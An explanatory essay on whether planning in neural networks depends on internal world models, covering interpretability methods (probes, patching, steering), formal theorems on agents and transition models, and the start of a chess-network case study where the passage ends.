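# Does learned planning in neural networks rely on internal world models? The interpretability evidence

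## What are planning and world models, and how can they be found inside a network?

In artificial intelligence, planning means forming possible sequences of actions, evaluating them by their predicted consequences and acting on the result. A world model is information inside a system about the environment in which it acts. Programmers of traditional chess software wrote both by hand, coding the rules of chess and a search procedure that applies them to try out lines of play. A neural network, by contrast, is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes until the outputs are good. Nobody specifies how the trained network should choose a move. Researchers have nevertheless found signs that some networks consider later moves when choosing the present one. It is harder to establish whether these networks also contain a model of their environment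 and whether their planning uses it.

Good performance does not settle whether a network has a world model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) points out that a program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to say such a program has a model of the game. The evidence has to come from the network's activations, the numbers its layers produce as they process an input. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies these activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

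### States, actions and two kinds of agent

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a class of methods for sequential decision problems (Murphy, 2024). In these problems, an agent acts on an environment, receives an observation, and acts again. A robot on a grid of nine squares can illustrate the terms.

```
3    .   .   .
2    .   #   C
1    R   .   .
     a   b   c
```

R is the robot, # is a wall and C is a charger. The robot can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall or off the edge leaves it where it is. The walls, the charger and the robot's starting square differ from puzzle to puzzle.

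A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, here the positions of the walls, the charger and the robot. An *action* is one of the four moves. The *transition function* gives the next state for any state and action. In the layout above, the robot can stand on seven squares before it reaches the charger and can choose among four moves on each, so a table of 28 entries describes the transition function completely. For example, moving right from a1 leads to b1, and moving up from b1 leaves the robot on b1 because of the wall.

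The usual formal framework is the Markov decision process, which *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) defines by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function and a discount factor γ. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state; on the grid, one state always has probability 1. The reward is 1 for the move that reaches the charger and 0 for every other move. A *policy* assigns a probability to each action in each state. The *value* of a state under a policy is the expected sum of later rewards, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ to the power t. With γ = 0.9, a robot on a1 that goes right, right, up earns its reward on the third move, so the value of a1 under that policy is 0.9² = 0.81. The longer route (up, up, right, right, down) takes five moves, so following it gives a1 a value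 of 0.9⁴, about 0.66.

A *policy network* is a neural network that takes a state and outputs a probability for each action, such as 0.90 for right and 0.08 for up on the grid above. Many game-playing networks also output an estimate of the state's value.

An agent can find a good policy "directly", in the words of *Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for High-Dimensional Problems, a Survey* (2020), or with the help of a transition model. A *model-based* agent has a separate component that holds something like the 28 entries, which it can use to try out moves before making them. A *model-free* agent has no such component, and training only adjusts its policy or value estimates based on the rewards. The label describes what the designers built, not what the weights contain after training.

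In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) observe that earlier work defined planning as using an explicit world model to select actions, which rules out planning in a model-free agent by definition. Under their broader definition, an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence, whatever method it uses to make the predictions. Whether planning needs a world model, which is trivially true under the older definition, then becomes mostly an empirical question, though the answer still depends partly on how much a prediction of consequences must contain to count as a transition model.

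### Four things that are easily run together

The term "world model" is little help here. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls its meaning surprisingly ambiguous and notes that in some usages even a policy implicitly contains a model of the world. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, distinguishes models used to understand the present situation from models used to predict what comes next. As the grid shows, a finer division is useful for game-playing networks.

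A *state representation* is a pattern of activations from which the current state can be read. For example, a network could learn a single reflex, which is to move the robot right if the square to the right is free and up otherwise. The network needs the robot's position and the walls next to it, so a researcher could read both from its activations. It doesn't represent any later moves, yet it solves the puzzle above in three moves, the fewest possible. It fails if there is a second wall on c1, because the robot moves to b1, can't go right, and keeps pushing up against the wall on b2 forever.

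A *future-move representation* is a pattern of activations from which a researcher can read a move the agent will make later. A network trained often enough on this layout might store "right, right, up" as a single unit and activate it when the picture appears. While the robot still stands on a1, a researcher could then read from the activations that the third move will be up, even if the network doesn't record where any of the moves leads. The stored third move might also have no effect on the robot's first move. *Look-ahead* also requires the representation of the later move to affect the choice of the present one. Similarly, for language models, *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) cites a probe that predicts GPT-2's output four tokens ahead from some of its layers, but the preceding text can make a later word likely without the model weighing any alternatives.

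A *transition model* is information about which state follows when the agent takes a given action in a given state. Suppose engineers train a network to predict the next picture of the grid from the current picture and a proposed move. To do this well, the network must contain the equivalent of all 28 entries, including those for moves that a sensible robot would never make. If the robot then picks any move that the network predicts will change the picture, it uses its transition model at every step and never bumps into a wall. But it wanders at random because it never looks more than one move ahead.

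*Search* is look-ahead that compares more than one line of moves. On the grid, a searching network would find that the bottom route reaches the charger in three moves and the top route in five, and choose right. With a wall on c1, it would find that the bottom route is blocked after b1, and choose up. The most obvious way to search is to apply a transition model repeatedly, but a network could also store whole routes as templates: the bottom route works if b1 and c1 are free, the top route works if a2, a3, b3 and c3 are free, and the network takes the shorter route that works. This network forms two sequences of moves, checks whether each would succeed and acts on the result, which comes close to satisfying the conditions that Bush and colleagues set for planning. However, it doesn't store what happens if the robot goes left from b3. One can argue that the templates are compressed facts about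 moves, and therefore a kind of transition model. But they cover only the moves on the stored routes, and a good part of the disagreement over planning networks is about whether that is enough to count as a transition model.

### A definition, and what it leaves out

Li and colleagues give the most exact account of when a network contains a world model. In their first example, a robot vacuum cleaner, the world is a living room, the network's input is a camera image, its output drives the motors, and the candidate world model is the robot's position on a floor plan.

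In symbols, W is the set of possible situations in the world and α is the observation function that turns a situation into an input, as the camera does. The network computes a function f from inputs X to outputs Y. Li and colleagues cut it at some layer, so that f = f₂ ∘ f₁, where f₁ turns the input into activations Z and f₂ turns the activations into the output. The world model M is a simplified description of the situation. The activations contain M if there is a function φ₁ from the world to M and a function g from the activations to M such that

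φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α.

In words, describing the situation directly must give the same answer as observing it, running the network up to the cut, and then reading the activations with g. On the grid, M could be the robot's column, numbered 0, 1 or 2.

Both φ₁ and g must be simple, and the researcher must specify beforehand what "simple" means. Usually g is linear (a weighted sum of activations) and φ₁ is something a person can understand. Without this restriction, every network would count as having a world model, because one could pick any g and define φ₁ as g ∘ f₁ ∘ α. In practice the two sides of the equation are only approximately equal. Li and colleagues interpret an imperfect fit as a sign that the world model explains part of the behaviour and cruder rules of thumb explain the rest.

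A world model is *learned*, in their terms, only if no equally simple function reads M straight from the input. Suppose the grid network receives the picture as 27 numbers, which mark whether each of the nine squares holds a wall, the robot or the charger. A weighted sum of those numbers already gives the robot's column. If a researcher then reads the column from a middle layer, the result shows little more than that the earlier layers preserved the information. Similarly, if a network receives the full board, as chess networks do, finding a readable copy of the board inside it does not show that it learned a world model.

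The case changes if the network receives only the list of moves so far. Suppose a robot starts on a1 and makes two moves, each left or right. Left-left leaves it in column 0. Left-right takes it to column 1, because the edge blocks the first move. Right-left brings it back to column 0, and right-right takes it to column 2. A linear function of the list adds a contribution from each move, so its results for left-left and right-right must have the same sum as its results for left-right and right-left. The actual columns sum to 2 and 1, so no linear function of the list gives the column. If a linear function of the activations does, the layers in between have computed something. When the input and the activations differ greatly in size, Li and colleagues suggest also checking whether a random function in place of f₁ would have worked as well.

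They add a matching condition for the output. A world model is *emergent* if no simple function recovers it from Y. This excludes trivial cases, such as a network that represents the robot's column because it has to output it.

None of this shows that the network uses M. The world model might be in one part of the activations while f₂ depends only on the other part. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model *causal* if M determines some aspect of the output that varies from case to case. Formally, there must be a function h that extracts this aspect from the output and a function φ₂ that computes it from M, with h ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g. Their example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of product reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when the researchers held that neuron at zero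 and positive text when they held it at one. The neuron was therefore a causal world model of the reviewer's mood, but it was far from a complete one because it did not determine which character came next.

All these conditions concern the present state. Li and colleagues do not require a network to be able to simulate the results of actions, and they leave a joint model of states, actions and results to others as an important extension. A network can therefore meet every one of their conditions and contain only a state representation. To show that a network has a transition model, researchers would need to find a simple function that takes the activations and a proposed action and returns the resulting state, for actions the agent rejects as well as those it takes.

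Such a finding could be informative even where the input shows the whole board. Whether "right" moves the robot depends on both the robot's square and the walls. A robot on a1 stays put if there is a wall on b1 and moves if the wall is on b3, while a robot on a3 does the opposite. No linear function of the picture gives the outcome, by the same adding-up argument. Facts about what moves do can therefore pass the test for being learned, even in networks where a copy of the board cannot.

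### Reading activations with probes

In practice, the function g is a *probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train after the network is finished to predict one chosen fact from its activations. To look for the robot's third move on the grid, they would run the network on thousands of puzzles, record the activations at some layer while the robot is still on its starting square, and note which move the robot later made third. A linear probe scores each of the four moves with a weighted sum of the activations, and training adjusts the weights until the correct move tends to score highest. Researchers then measure how often the probe is right on new puzzles.

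High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information. But the third move can be computed from the picture, so a large enough probe could take activations that merely copy the picture, solve the maze itself and output the right answer. More generally, *Excess Separability* (2026) states that a sufficiently expressive probe recovers any property that is computable from the input, so accuracy means nothing without a baseline.

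Researchers therefore train control probes. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same probe on a task with random labels, which it can solve only by memorising. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. A probe that scores 90 per cent on third moves and 85 per cent on random labels has a selectivity of 5 points, and its capacity to memorise could account for nearly all of its success. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reports that linear probes tend to be selective while non-linear ones do not, and that this control suits facts about single words better than facts about whole sentences. Two other comparisons are easy to apply to games. Researchers can train the probe on the activations of a network with random weights, which often preserve a surprising amount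 of information, or on the raw input, as Bush and colleagues do. If a linear probe can predict the third move from the activations but not from the raw input, the network has done some of the computation needed to predict it.

A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the network may still encode the fact outside the probed layer or in a form too complex for that kind of probe to read.

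The more serious limit is that even a successful, well-controlled probe shows only correlation. Barez and colleagues note that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Belinkov describes an experiment with Ravichander and Hovy in which they trained networks on data where a property never varied and so could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict that property. Barez and colleagues therefore treat probes as a way to generate hypotheses that other experiments must test.

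### Changing activations

Those other experiments interfere with the network while it runs. The most widely used is *activation patching*, which *PatchLens* (2026) describes as three runs on two inputs. The grid above is the open puzzle, where the best first move is right. The blocked puzzle is the same grid with an extra wall on c1, which makes the best first move up. The researcher runs the network on both and saves the activations from the blocked puzzle. The third run uses the open puzzle again, but the researcher overwrites the activations in one place, such as those for square c1 in the fourth layer, with the saved ones. If the output flips from right to up, the choice depends on something those activations carry.

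What a patch tests depends on its direction. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), copying activations from the blocked run into the open one tests whether the original activations were necessary to keep the behaviour, while copying from the open run into the blocked one tests whether the copied activations suffice to restore it. Neither result implies the other. Suppose that the network moves right only if one component signals that b1 is free *and* another signals that c1 is free, and that the blocked puzzle has walls on both squares. Replacing either component's activations in the open run with those from the blocked run breaks the behaviour, so both components appear necessary. Restoring just one in the blocked run changes nothing, because the other still signals a wall. If the two components instead do the same job and either is enough,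 restoring one in the blocked run brings the behaviour back, but replacing one in the open run has no effect. Real networks contain such backup components. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work in which backups made up for about 70 per cent of the contribution that the researchers had removed.

Patching can detect only components whose activity differs between the two inputs. If the puzzles differ only by the extra wall on c1, patching cannot detect the component that tracks b1, because b1 is free in both. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the results also depend on how success is measured and how the second input is produced. It also gives tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting an input push a model outside its normal operation.

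Patching has a subtler problem when the question is about planning. When a patch at c1 flips the move, the activations there may have carried a fact about the present state, that c1 holds a wall, or about a future move, that the robot will pass through c1. The flip is the same in both cases, and neither fact is the transition fact that moving right from b1 leads to c1. Probes help to separate these readings, which is one reason to combine the methods. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) combines them and reports that probes detect information, such as the opponent's moves, beyond what patching shows to be necessary.

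*Ablation* is a blunter method, in which the researcher sets a component's activations to zero, or to their average over many inputs, and observes what the network can no longer do. A loss of performance shows that the component mattered, but not which of its information the network needed, because ablation removes all of it at once. It also tends to put the network into conditions that never arise in normal use. A more selective form erases a single direction. If w is the direction that a probe uses to read some fact, the researcher replaces the activations h with h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w, which removes the part of h along w and leaves the rest unchanged. If the robot's play gets worse, the erased information probably contributed. If nothing changes, the network may hold a second copy. Barez and colleagues also warn that erasure can leave traces of the information or damage neighbouring information,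 and that the components researchers identify as responsible for a behaviour typically account for 60 to 80 per cent of it.

*Steering* adds a vector v to the activations h instead of removing information from them. The researcher replaces h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. For instance, v could be the average activations on puzzles with a wall on c1 minus the average on puzzles without one. If the robot now goes up on the open puzzle, as though c1 had a wall, the direction has causal influence on the choice. This is strong evidence that the information matters, but weak evidence about how the network uses it, because the added vector may disturb several things at once or produce the expected move through a computation that the network does not normally use. A direction that works on one set of puzzles may also fail on another.

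All of these tools are harder to apply to a transition model, because the target is a rule and no two ordinary puzzles differ in their rules. In the grid example, an experiment would be decisive if a researcher could locate the model's entry for moving right from b1 and edit it so that the move leaves the robot on b1, while the picture still shows c1 as free. A network that plans by stepping through its transition model should then treat the bottom route as blocked and choose up. A network that picks between stored routes would still choose right, because it doesn't use that entry to make its choice.

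## Why would planning be expected to require a world model?

To choose between two routes, the robot on the grid needs some way to tell which moves lead to the charger. A transition model contains information about what moves do, so it is natural to expect one inside anything that plans. Such a model is also more compact than a list of memorised answers. A three-by-three grid allows 9,216 puzzles, with nine possible squares for the robot, eight for the charger, and a wall or no wall on each of the other seven (9 × 8 × 2⁷). A network could memorise an answer to each puzzle, but one rule covers them all: a move succeeds unless a wall or the edge is in the way. The rule stays the same length on larger grids, even though the number of puzzles grows exponentially with the number of squares.

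A planner is therefore likely to learn a transition model, but it doesn't have to. Training could produce something in between, such as stored routes that work for most puzzles. The claim that planning *requires* a world model is a proposed bridge principle, a rule about how two separately defined concepts constrain each other.

### Lewis's bridge between chance and belief

The best-known bridge principle links two concepts of probability. In 1945 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap distinguished the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis from an outcome's long-run frequency, and held that both concepts were legitimate. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), David Lewis kept the division but replaced confirmation with *credence*, a person's degree of belief, and frequency with *chance*, the objective tendency of a single event to happen. For example, a tritium atom has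 a certain chance of decaying within a year, whatever anyone believes about it. Frequency can't substitute for chance because the two can differ. If someone tosses a fair coin ten times, there is about a 75 per cent chance that the number of heads will not be five.

Lewis then stated how the two concepts constrain each other. Under his Principal Principle, a reasonable person who is certain that an event has chance x, and has no direct news of the outcome, believes to degree x that it will happen. In symbols,

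C(A | X and E) = x,

where A is the event, C is a reasonable initial credence function, X is the proposition that the chance of A equals x, and E is any other admissible evidence. Someone who is certain that a coin has a 50 per cent chance of heads should expect heads to degree 50 per cent, even if the coin landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, because past tosses matter only through what they show about the chance. The testimony of a witness who saw the coin land bears on the outcome directly, and Lewis excludes such evidence as inadmissible. Where the chance itself is uncertain, the principle yields a weighted average. A person who gives 27 per cent credence to a chance of 50 per cent, 22 per cent to a chance of 35 per cent and 51 per cent to a chance of 80 per cent should expect heads to degree 62 per cent.

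One can estimate the chance of heads from how the coin is made, estimate a person's credence from the bets she accepts, and check whether the two numbers agree, because nothing here defines chance as a kind of belief or belief as an estimate of chance.

### The corresponding proposal for agency

Agency can similarly be divided into having goals, modelling the world, forming plans and acting on them, each with its own definition and evidence. A bridge principle would state which combinations are possible. The proposal here is that anything that plans must also model its world. Lewis's principle is a norm, which still holds when a person unreasonably ignores it, whereas this proposal is a factual claim that a single planning network without a world model would refute.

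The claim that planning requires a world model is weak if a state representation counts as a world model, since even the reflex that moves the robot right when it can and up otherwise has a state representation. The two interesting versions of the claim concern transition models.

- **Co-occurrence claim:** for every network and every environment, if the network plans in that environment, it contains a transition model of that environment.
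- **Reliance claim:** if the network plans in that environment, it contains such a transition model, and its planning computation uses the model to predict the consequences of the action sequences it considers.

If planning relies on a world model, then any network that plans must have one, so reliance implies co-occurrence. The converse doesn't hold, because a network could plan and have a world model without using it to plan. Both claims are about systems that plan, so a system that has a world model but doesn't plan refutes neither. A weather simulator, for example, contains a detailed model of how the atmosphere changes but doesn't choose actions. The grid networks from the previous section and one new case illustrate what would count as a counterexample.

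| Grid network | Does it plan? | Does it have a transition model? | Co-occurrence claim | Reliance claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex: right if possible, otherwise up | No | No | Untouched | Untouched |
| Predicts every move, then wanders at random | No | Yes | Untouched | Untouched |
| Searches by applying its transition model | Yes | Yes, and uses it to plan | Fits | Fits |
| Picks among stored routes, with an idle predictor alongside | Yes | Yes, but doesn't use it to plan | Fits | Refuted |
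| Picks among stored routes, with no predictor | Yes | No | Refuted | Refuted |

The last two rows depend on the assumptions that picking among stored routes is planning and that the routes are not a transition model. Someone defending the principle can dispute either assumption, so the principle may be unfalsifiable.

### Is it true by definition?

Under the older definition, which Bush and colleagues trace to Hamrick and colleagues (2020), among others, planning means using an explicit world model, so both claims hold automatically. An agent that compared routes and acted on the comparison without a model would count as a non-planner rather than a counterexample. Whether a given network plans is still an empirical question, and evidence that it has a transition model becomes part of the evidence that it plans.

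The broader definition that Bush and colleagues adopt, which they note is similar to how neuroscientists understand planning, requires only that a network predict the consequences of actions. The objection can be raised again here, since predicting consequences surely involves having information about what follows from actions, but how much information depends on which consequences the network predicts. A network might predict only the value of each route, such as 0.81 for the bottom and 0.66 for the top, without predicting where any single move leads. It might predict only whether a whole route will reach the charger. It might predict the robot's square after each move of its preferred route, but not after the moves it rejects. Only a network that predicts the next state for any action in any state has the equivalent of the full table of 28 entries.

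On a generous reading, each of these networks evaluates plans by their predicted consequences. A planner without a full transition model is therefore logically possible under the broader definition. The co-occurrence claim is that no such planner exists. The reliance claim goes further, because a network might hold all 28 entries and still evaluate its plans some other way.

Lewis's treatment of chance suggests the best reply to the charge of circularity. He used the Principal Principle to constrain analyses of chance, not to define it, and left open whether chance could be analysed in terms of credence or frequency, provided the analysis didn't conflict with the principle. Similarly, researchers can identify planning by one set of tests (a representation of later moves, a comparison between lines, an effect on the present move) and a transition model by another (a readable next state for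 each proposed action). Since a network can pass one set and fail the other, the principle that planning requires a transition model can be wrong.

This reply, however, requires researchers to decide before the experiment how much prediction counts as a transition model. Otherwise a defender can call any leftover information an "implicit model" and a critic can dismiss any model as too narrow. Bridge principles seem prone to this sort of dispute. Bradley (2024), in *The Principal Principle and the contingent a priori*, defends a revised link between chance and credence against a charge of triviality. Barrett and Chen (2025), in *Algorithmic Randomness, Exchangeability, and the Principal Principle*, derive Lewis's principle in a way they say avoids circularity.

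### The good regulator theorem

Another way to avoid the charge is to start from something measurable, such as success at a task, and prove that success requires a model. Conant and Ashby attempted this in 1970 with a theorem published as "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system."

A regulator is anything that acts on a system to keep some outcome steady. For example, a controller might keep a room at 20 degrees by setting a heater to off in warm weather, low in mild weather and high in cold weather. Entropy measures how much the outcome varies. It is zero if the outcome is always the same and one bit if two outcomes are equally likely. According to *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), Conant and Ashby's theorem proves that, under several strong assumptions, an agent that minimises the entropy of its environment must have a deterministic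 policy. In the example, the policy assigns one heater setting to each kind of weather. Conant and Ashby interpreted this assignment as a model of the system.

This is a very thin sense of "model", and the robot's reflex has as much of one as the controller does. As Richens and colleagues point out, the assignment may be constant. If the room is so well insulated that the low setting keeps it at 20 degrees in any weather, a controller that always chooses low qualifies, although it carries no information about the weather. Even the varied assignment gives only an action for each state. It doesn't include the temperature that would result from running the heater on high on a warm day, which is the kind of fact a transition model needs.

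Li and colleagues instead object to the theorem's premises, which they consider highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings. Low entropy is an odd standard of success, since a room always at 40 degrees is as steady as one always at 20. The theorem also concerns an optimal regulator with no superfluous parts, while training makes networks good at a task without making them optimal or minimal. It therefore gives no real support to either claim about planning.

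### A theorem about agents with many goals

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove that anyone who can query a sufficiently capable agent can recover the transition function of its environment from the agent's choices alone. This is much closer to the result needed to support the principle.

Their environment is a Markov decision process without a reward. It has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and chooses each action deterministically, based on its goal and the history so far. The simplest goals require the agent to be in a certain state, or take a certain action, now, at the next step or eventually. These combine into sequences, such as "eventually reach c2, then eventually reach a3", and a goal's *depth* is the number of simple goals in the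 sequence. A goal can also offer alternative sequences, any one of which satisfies it.

The only assumption about the agent's ability is a *regret bound*, a limit on how far it falls short of the best possible agent. For every goal up to depth n,

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds),

where δ is the failure rate. If the best agent could achieve a goal 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must achieve it at least 72 per cent of the time. The definition says nothing about how the agent works, what its designers built or whether it plans.

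From this assumption, Richens and colleagues prove that for goal depths above 1 the policy determines an estimate p̂ of every transition probability p, with an error of at most

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose that the floor of the grid is slippery, so that a move right from a1 takes the robot to b1 with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves it where it is, and that the robot can drive off the charger again, so every square remains reachable. For an agent with δ = 0.1 on goals up to depth 41, the error bound is about 0.11. At depth 401 it falls to 0.034. An agent with δ = 0.9 may fall far short of what is achievable, but the bound is also 0.11 if the agent meets that low standard on goals up to depth 361. If moves never slip, every transition probability is 0 or 1 and the bound is zero, so the researcher recovers the rules exactly.

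### Recovering a probability from choices

The proof offers the agent a series of bets. The goal requires the robot to visit a1 ten times and move right each time, and its first move commits it to one of two targets. If it first moves right, it must land on b1 at most k times to succeed, and if it first moves up, it must land there more than k times. After that it can't influence the count, since each attempt lands on b1 with probability 0.7 whatever route the robot takes back to a1, so its chance of success depends on choosing the better target.

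| k | Chance of at most k landings | Chance of more than k landings | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | up |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | up |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | right |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | right |

The researcher raises k until the agent's first move changes. An optimal agent switches at k = 7. Subtracting a half and dividing by the number of attempts gives an estimate of 6.5/10 = 0.65, when the true value is 0.7. With 100 attempts, the switch comes at 70 and the estimate is 0.695. A weaker agent with δ = 0.5 may switch at 6, 7 or 8 in the ten-attempt case, so the estimate can range from 0.55 to 0.75. Ten attempts correspond to a goal of depth 21, because the opening move counts as one subgoal and each attempt adds two (reach a1 and move right, then land on the right square). The researcher repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome.

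The argument applies only to agents whose goals extend over several steps. For agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover any of the world model. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to produce the desired next state, but not how likely. If all actions in a state have the same effect, every choice is optimal whether the chance of success is 1 per cent or 99 per cent, so the chance cannot be inferred from the agent's choice. This fits the intuition behind the bridge principle, that a transition model becomes necessary when an agent has to chain consequences together.

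Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered probabilities were still fairly accurate. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. But these were model-based agents, which learned an explicit transition model and planned with it. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can extract a model that researchers already know is there, not that a network trained without an explicit model would learn one.

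The theorem also doesn't transfer directly to the game-playing networks that interpretability researchers study. A chess network is trained for one goal, winning, and has no input through which a researcher could give it bets on how often a move will succeed. Chess and Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets, also contain irreversible moves, so a player can't always return to an earlier position to try again. Treating the start of a new game as a transition would solve this second problem but not the first.

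### Randomness and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The argument can still apply to an agent that acts randomly. An agent that chooses its target by flipping a coin reveals nothing, but it wins only half the time. That can be as little as half the best agent's success rate, so the coin-flipper satisfies the regret bound only if δ is 0.5 or more. With a smaller δ, the agent has to favour the better target whenever the two differ enough. If δ = 0.2, for example, it must open with the better move more than half the time when that target has more than a 62.5 per cent chance of success. The researcher therefore looks for the point at which the agent's more frequent first move changes. In an example with p = 0.35, 20 attempts and δ = 0.2, the switch came at 6, which gives an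 estimate of 0.30, though it could also have come at 5 or 7.

The guarantee is looser for a random policy than for a deterministic one. On the slippery grid, with 100 attempts and δ = 0.2, the bounds are about 0.08 and 0.05, respectively.

Cifuentes also shows that the agent needn't see the full state. This is surprising, because the theorem then covers worlds in which all states look alike and the agent never knows where it is. The theorem still holds because success on the test goals doesn't depend on skilful movement. An agent that wanders at random will eventually reach a1 and move right as often as the goal requires, so the only decision that matters is the opening bet. The goals refer to true states, so the agent can succeed without being able to tell that it has. If they referred to observations instead, an optimal agent in a world where everything looks the same would not need to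 know the transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the result false.

His last extension simplifies the bets for deterministic agents. The original goals offer 1,024 alternative sequences for ten attempts, but two are enough. On the slippery grid, an optimal agent prefers a target of ten successes in a row (probability 0.028) to one of three failures in a row (0.027), but prefers two failures in a row (0.09) to ten successes. Those two choices show that p is between about 0.698 and 0.755. An agent's choices can therefore reveal the transition function even if the agent isn't competent at every imaginable goal.

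### A recoverable model need not be one that the agent consults

These theorems establish that a capable agent's choices determine the transition function. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that this proves a model is encoded in the policy, but not that the agent uses it, for planning or anything else. For example, the recovery procedure would work on an enormous table that lists the best action for every goal and history, just as it does on any other optimal agent. But a program that looks up its moves in that table never predicts a next state, just as the tic-tac-toe program in the previous section never uses the rules of the game.

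Whether the table contains a transition model depends on the standard. Richens and colleagues would count it as containing one because a procedure can recover the model from the table. Li and colleagues require that a simple function be able to read a state model. If that requirement is extended to transitions, the table probably does not qualify, because a procedure that poses a series of elaborate bets to estimate one probability is not simple in the way that a weighted sum of activations is. The theorems therefore support a weak form of the co-occurrence claim for broadly capable agents, but they do not settle the form that interpretability researchers can test, and they do not address the reliance claim.

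The theorems also start from competence at many goals, whereas the bridge principle starts from planning. As the wandering agent shows, an agent can meet the theorems' tests without planning a route. A network may also plan well towards a single goal and so fall outside the theorems. Finally, an agent may have a good transition model but plan badly with it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure could miss such a model and that a probe might find it.

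The paper also describes a variant that comes closer to what the agent itself relies on. If the agent acts nearly optimally *according to its own model*, the same procedure recovers that model, including its mistakes. A robot whose model gives the move from a1 to b1 a probability of 0.4 would bet based on that probability, so the researcher would recover 0.4 rather than the true 0.7. But this variant assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it, which is what is in dispute.

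### What should a researcher find inside a planning network?

Only examining a network's internals can settle the remaining question. To establish that a network plans, Bush and colleagues propose probing for concepts that correspond to future actions or their effects, looking for signs that the network forms and improves plans, and altering the plans to see whether behaviour follows. A network that picks among stored routes could pass all of these tests, so under the bridge principle researchers should find something more than these tests detect.

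If the co-occurrence claim is right, a simple probe should pass the previous section's test for a transition model, including for rejected moves. When the robot plans to go right, right, up, its activations should still encode that moving up from b1 fails, even though the plan omits that move. A probe that works only along the chosen route has found only a future-move representation and the expected results of those moves. The probe should also work on layouts that weren't in the training data.

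The reliance claim implies stronger predictions. If a researcher edits the model's entry for one move, as in the experiment imagined at the end of the previous section, every plan that includes that move should change and no other plan should. Damage to the model should also affect long plans more than short ones, because errors compound. If each predicted step is still correct 95 per cent of the time after the damage, and errors are independent, a three-step prediction is entirely correct 86 per cent of the time and a twenty-step prediction only 36 per cent.

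Richens and colleagues warn that such interventions can be circular. They argue that requiring an agent to adapt sensibly when someone edits its model assumes that the agent performs well under interventions, and Richens and Everitt had shown in 2024 that an agent that adapts to enough changes in its environment must have a causal model. The warning applies to anyone who assumes the agent will adapt, but not to an experiment in which the plan may fail to change. It is harder to dismiss the related worry that a probe fitted with known answers, rather than the network, may supply part of the model, which is why the comparisons with raw inputs and untrained networks matter.

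A negative result also needs careful interpretation, because a network can apply a rule without storing the rule's results anywhere. On the grid, one layer might pass a signal from each square to its neighbours unless a wall blocks the way. The weights that pass the signal would then contain the rule for movement, and a probe for a list of next states might find nothing, even though the network applied the rule at every step of its planning. A search for a transition model therefore has to cover the weights as well as the activations.

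## Does a chess network look ahead, and what does it know about the moves?

Some winning chess moves look like blunders until you consider the moves that follow. In the puzzle below, White wins by giving away a knight. The diagram shows the position just after the knight (N) has moved to g6, where it attacks the black king (k) on h8. It omits the pieces that play no part.

```
8   .  .  .  .  k
7   .  .  .  .  p
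6   .  .  .  N  .
5   .  .  .  .  .
4   R  .  .  .  .
    d  e  f  g  h
```

Black can only respond by taking the knight with the pawn (p) on h7. This opens the h-file, the column the king is on, and White's rook (R) moves from d4 to h4, giving checkmate. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) use this puzzle as their running example in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They count each player's move separately, so the knight makes the first move, the pawn the second and the rook the third. The network they studied chooses the knight move, and its choice depends on activations at h4, the square where the rook will land two moves later.

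### A network trained on the results of search

The network belongs to Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a tree search. The search explores possible continuations one at a time. From each position s, it follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Q is the average evaluation of the positions found beyond that move, P is the probability the network gives it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and the sum runs over all legal moves b in the position. The factor c grows slowly with the number of visits. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages. Promising moves therefore collect more visits, and the program plays the move with the most visits at the end of the search. The program applies the rules of chess at every step, so the search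 has a perfect, hand-written transition model.

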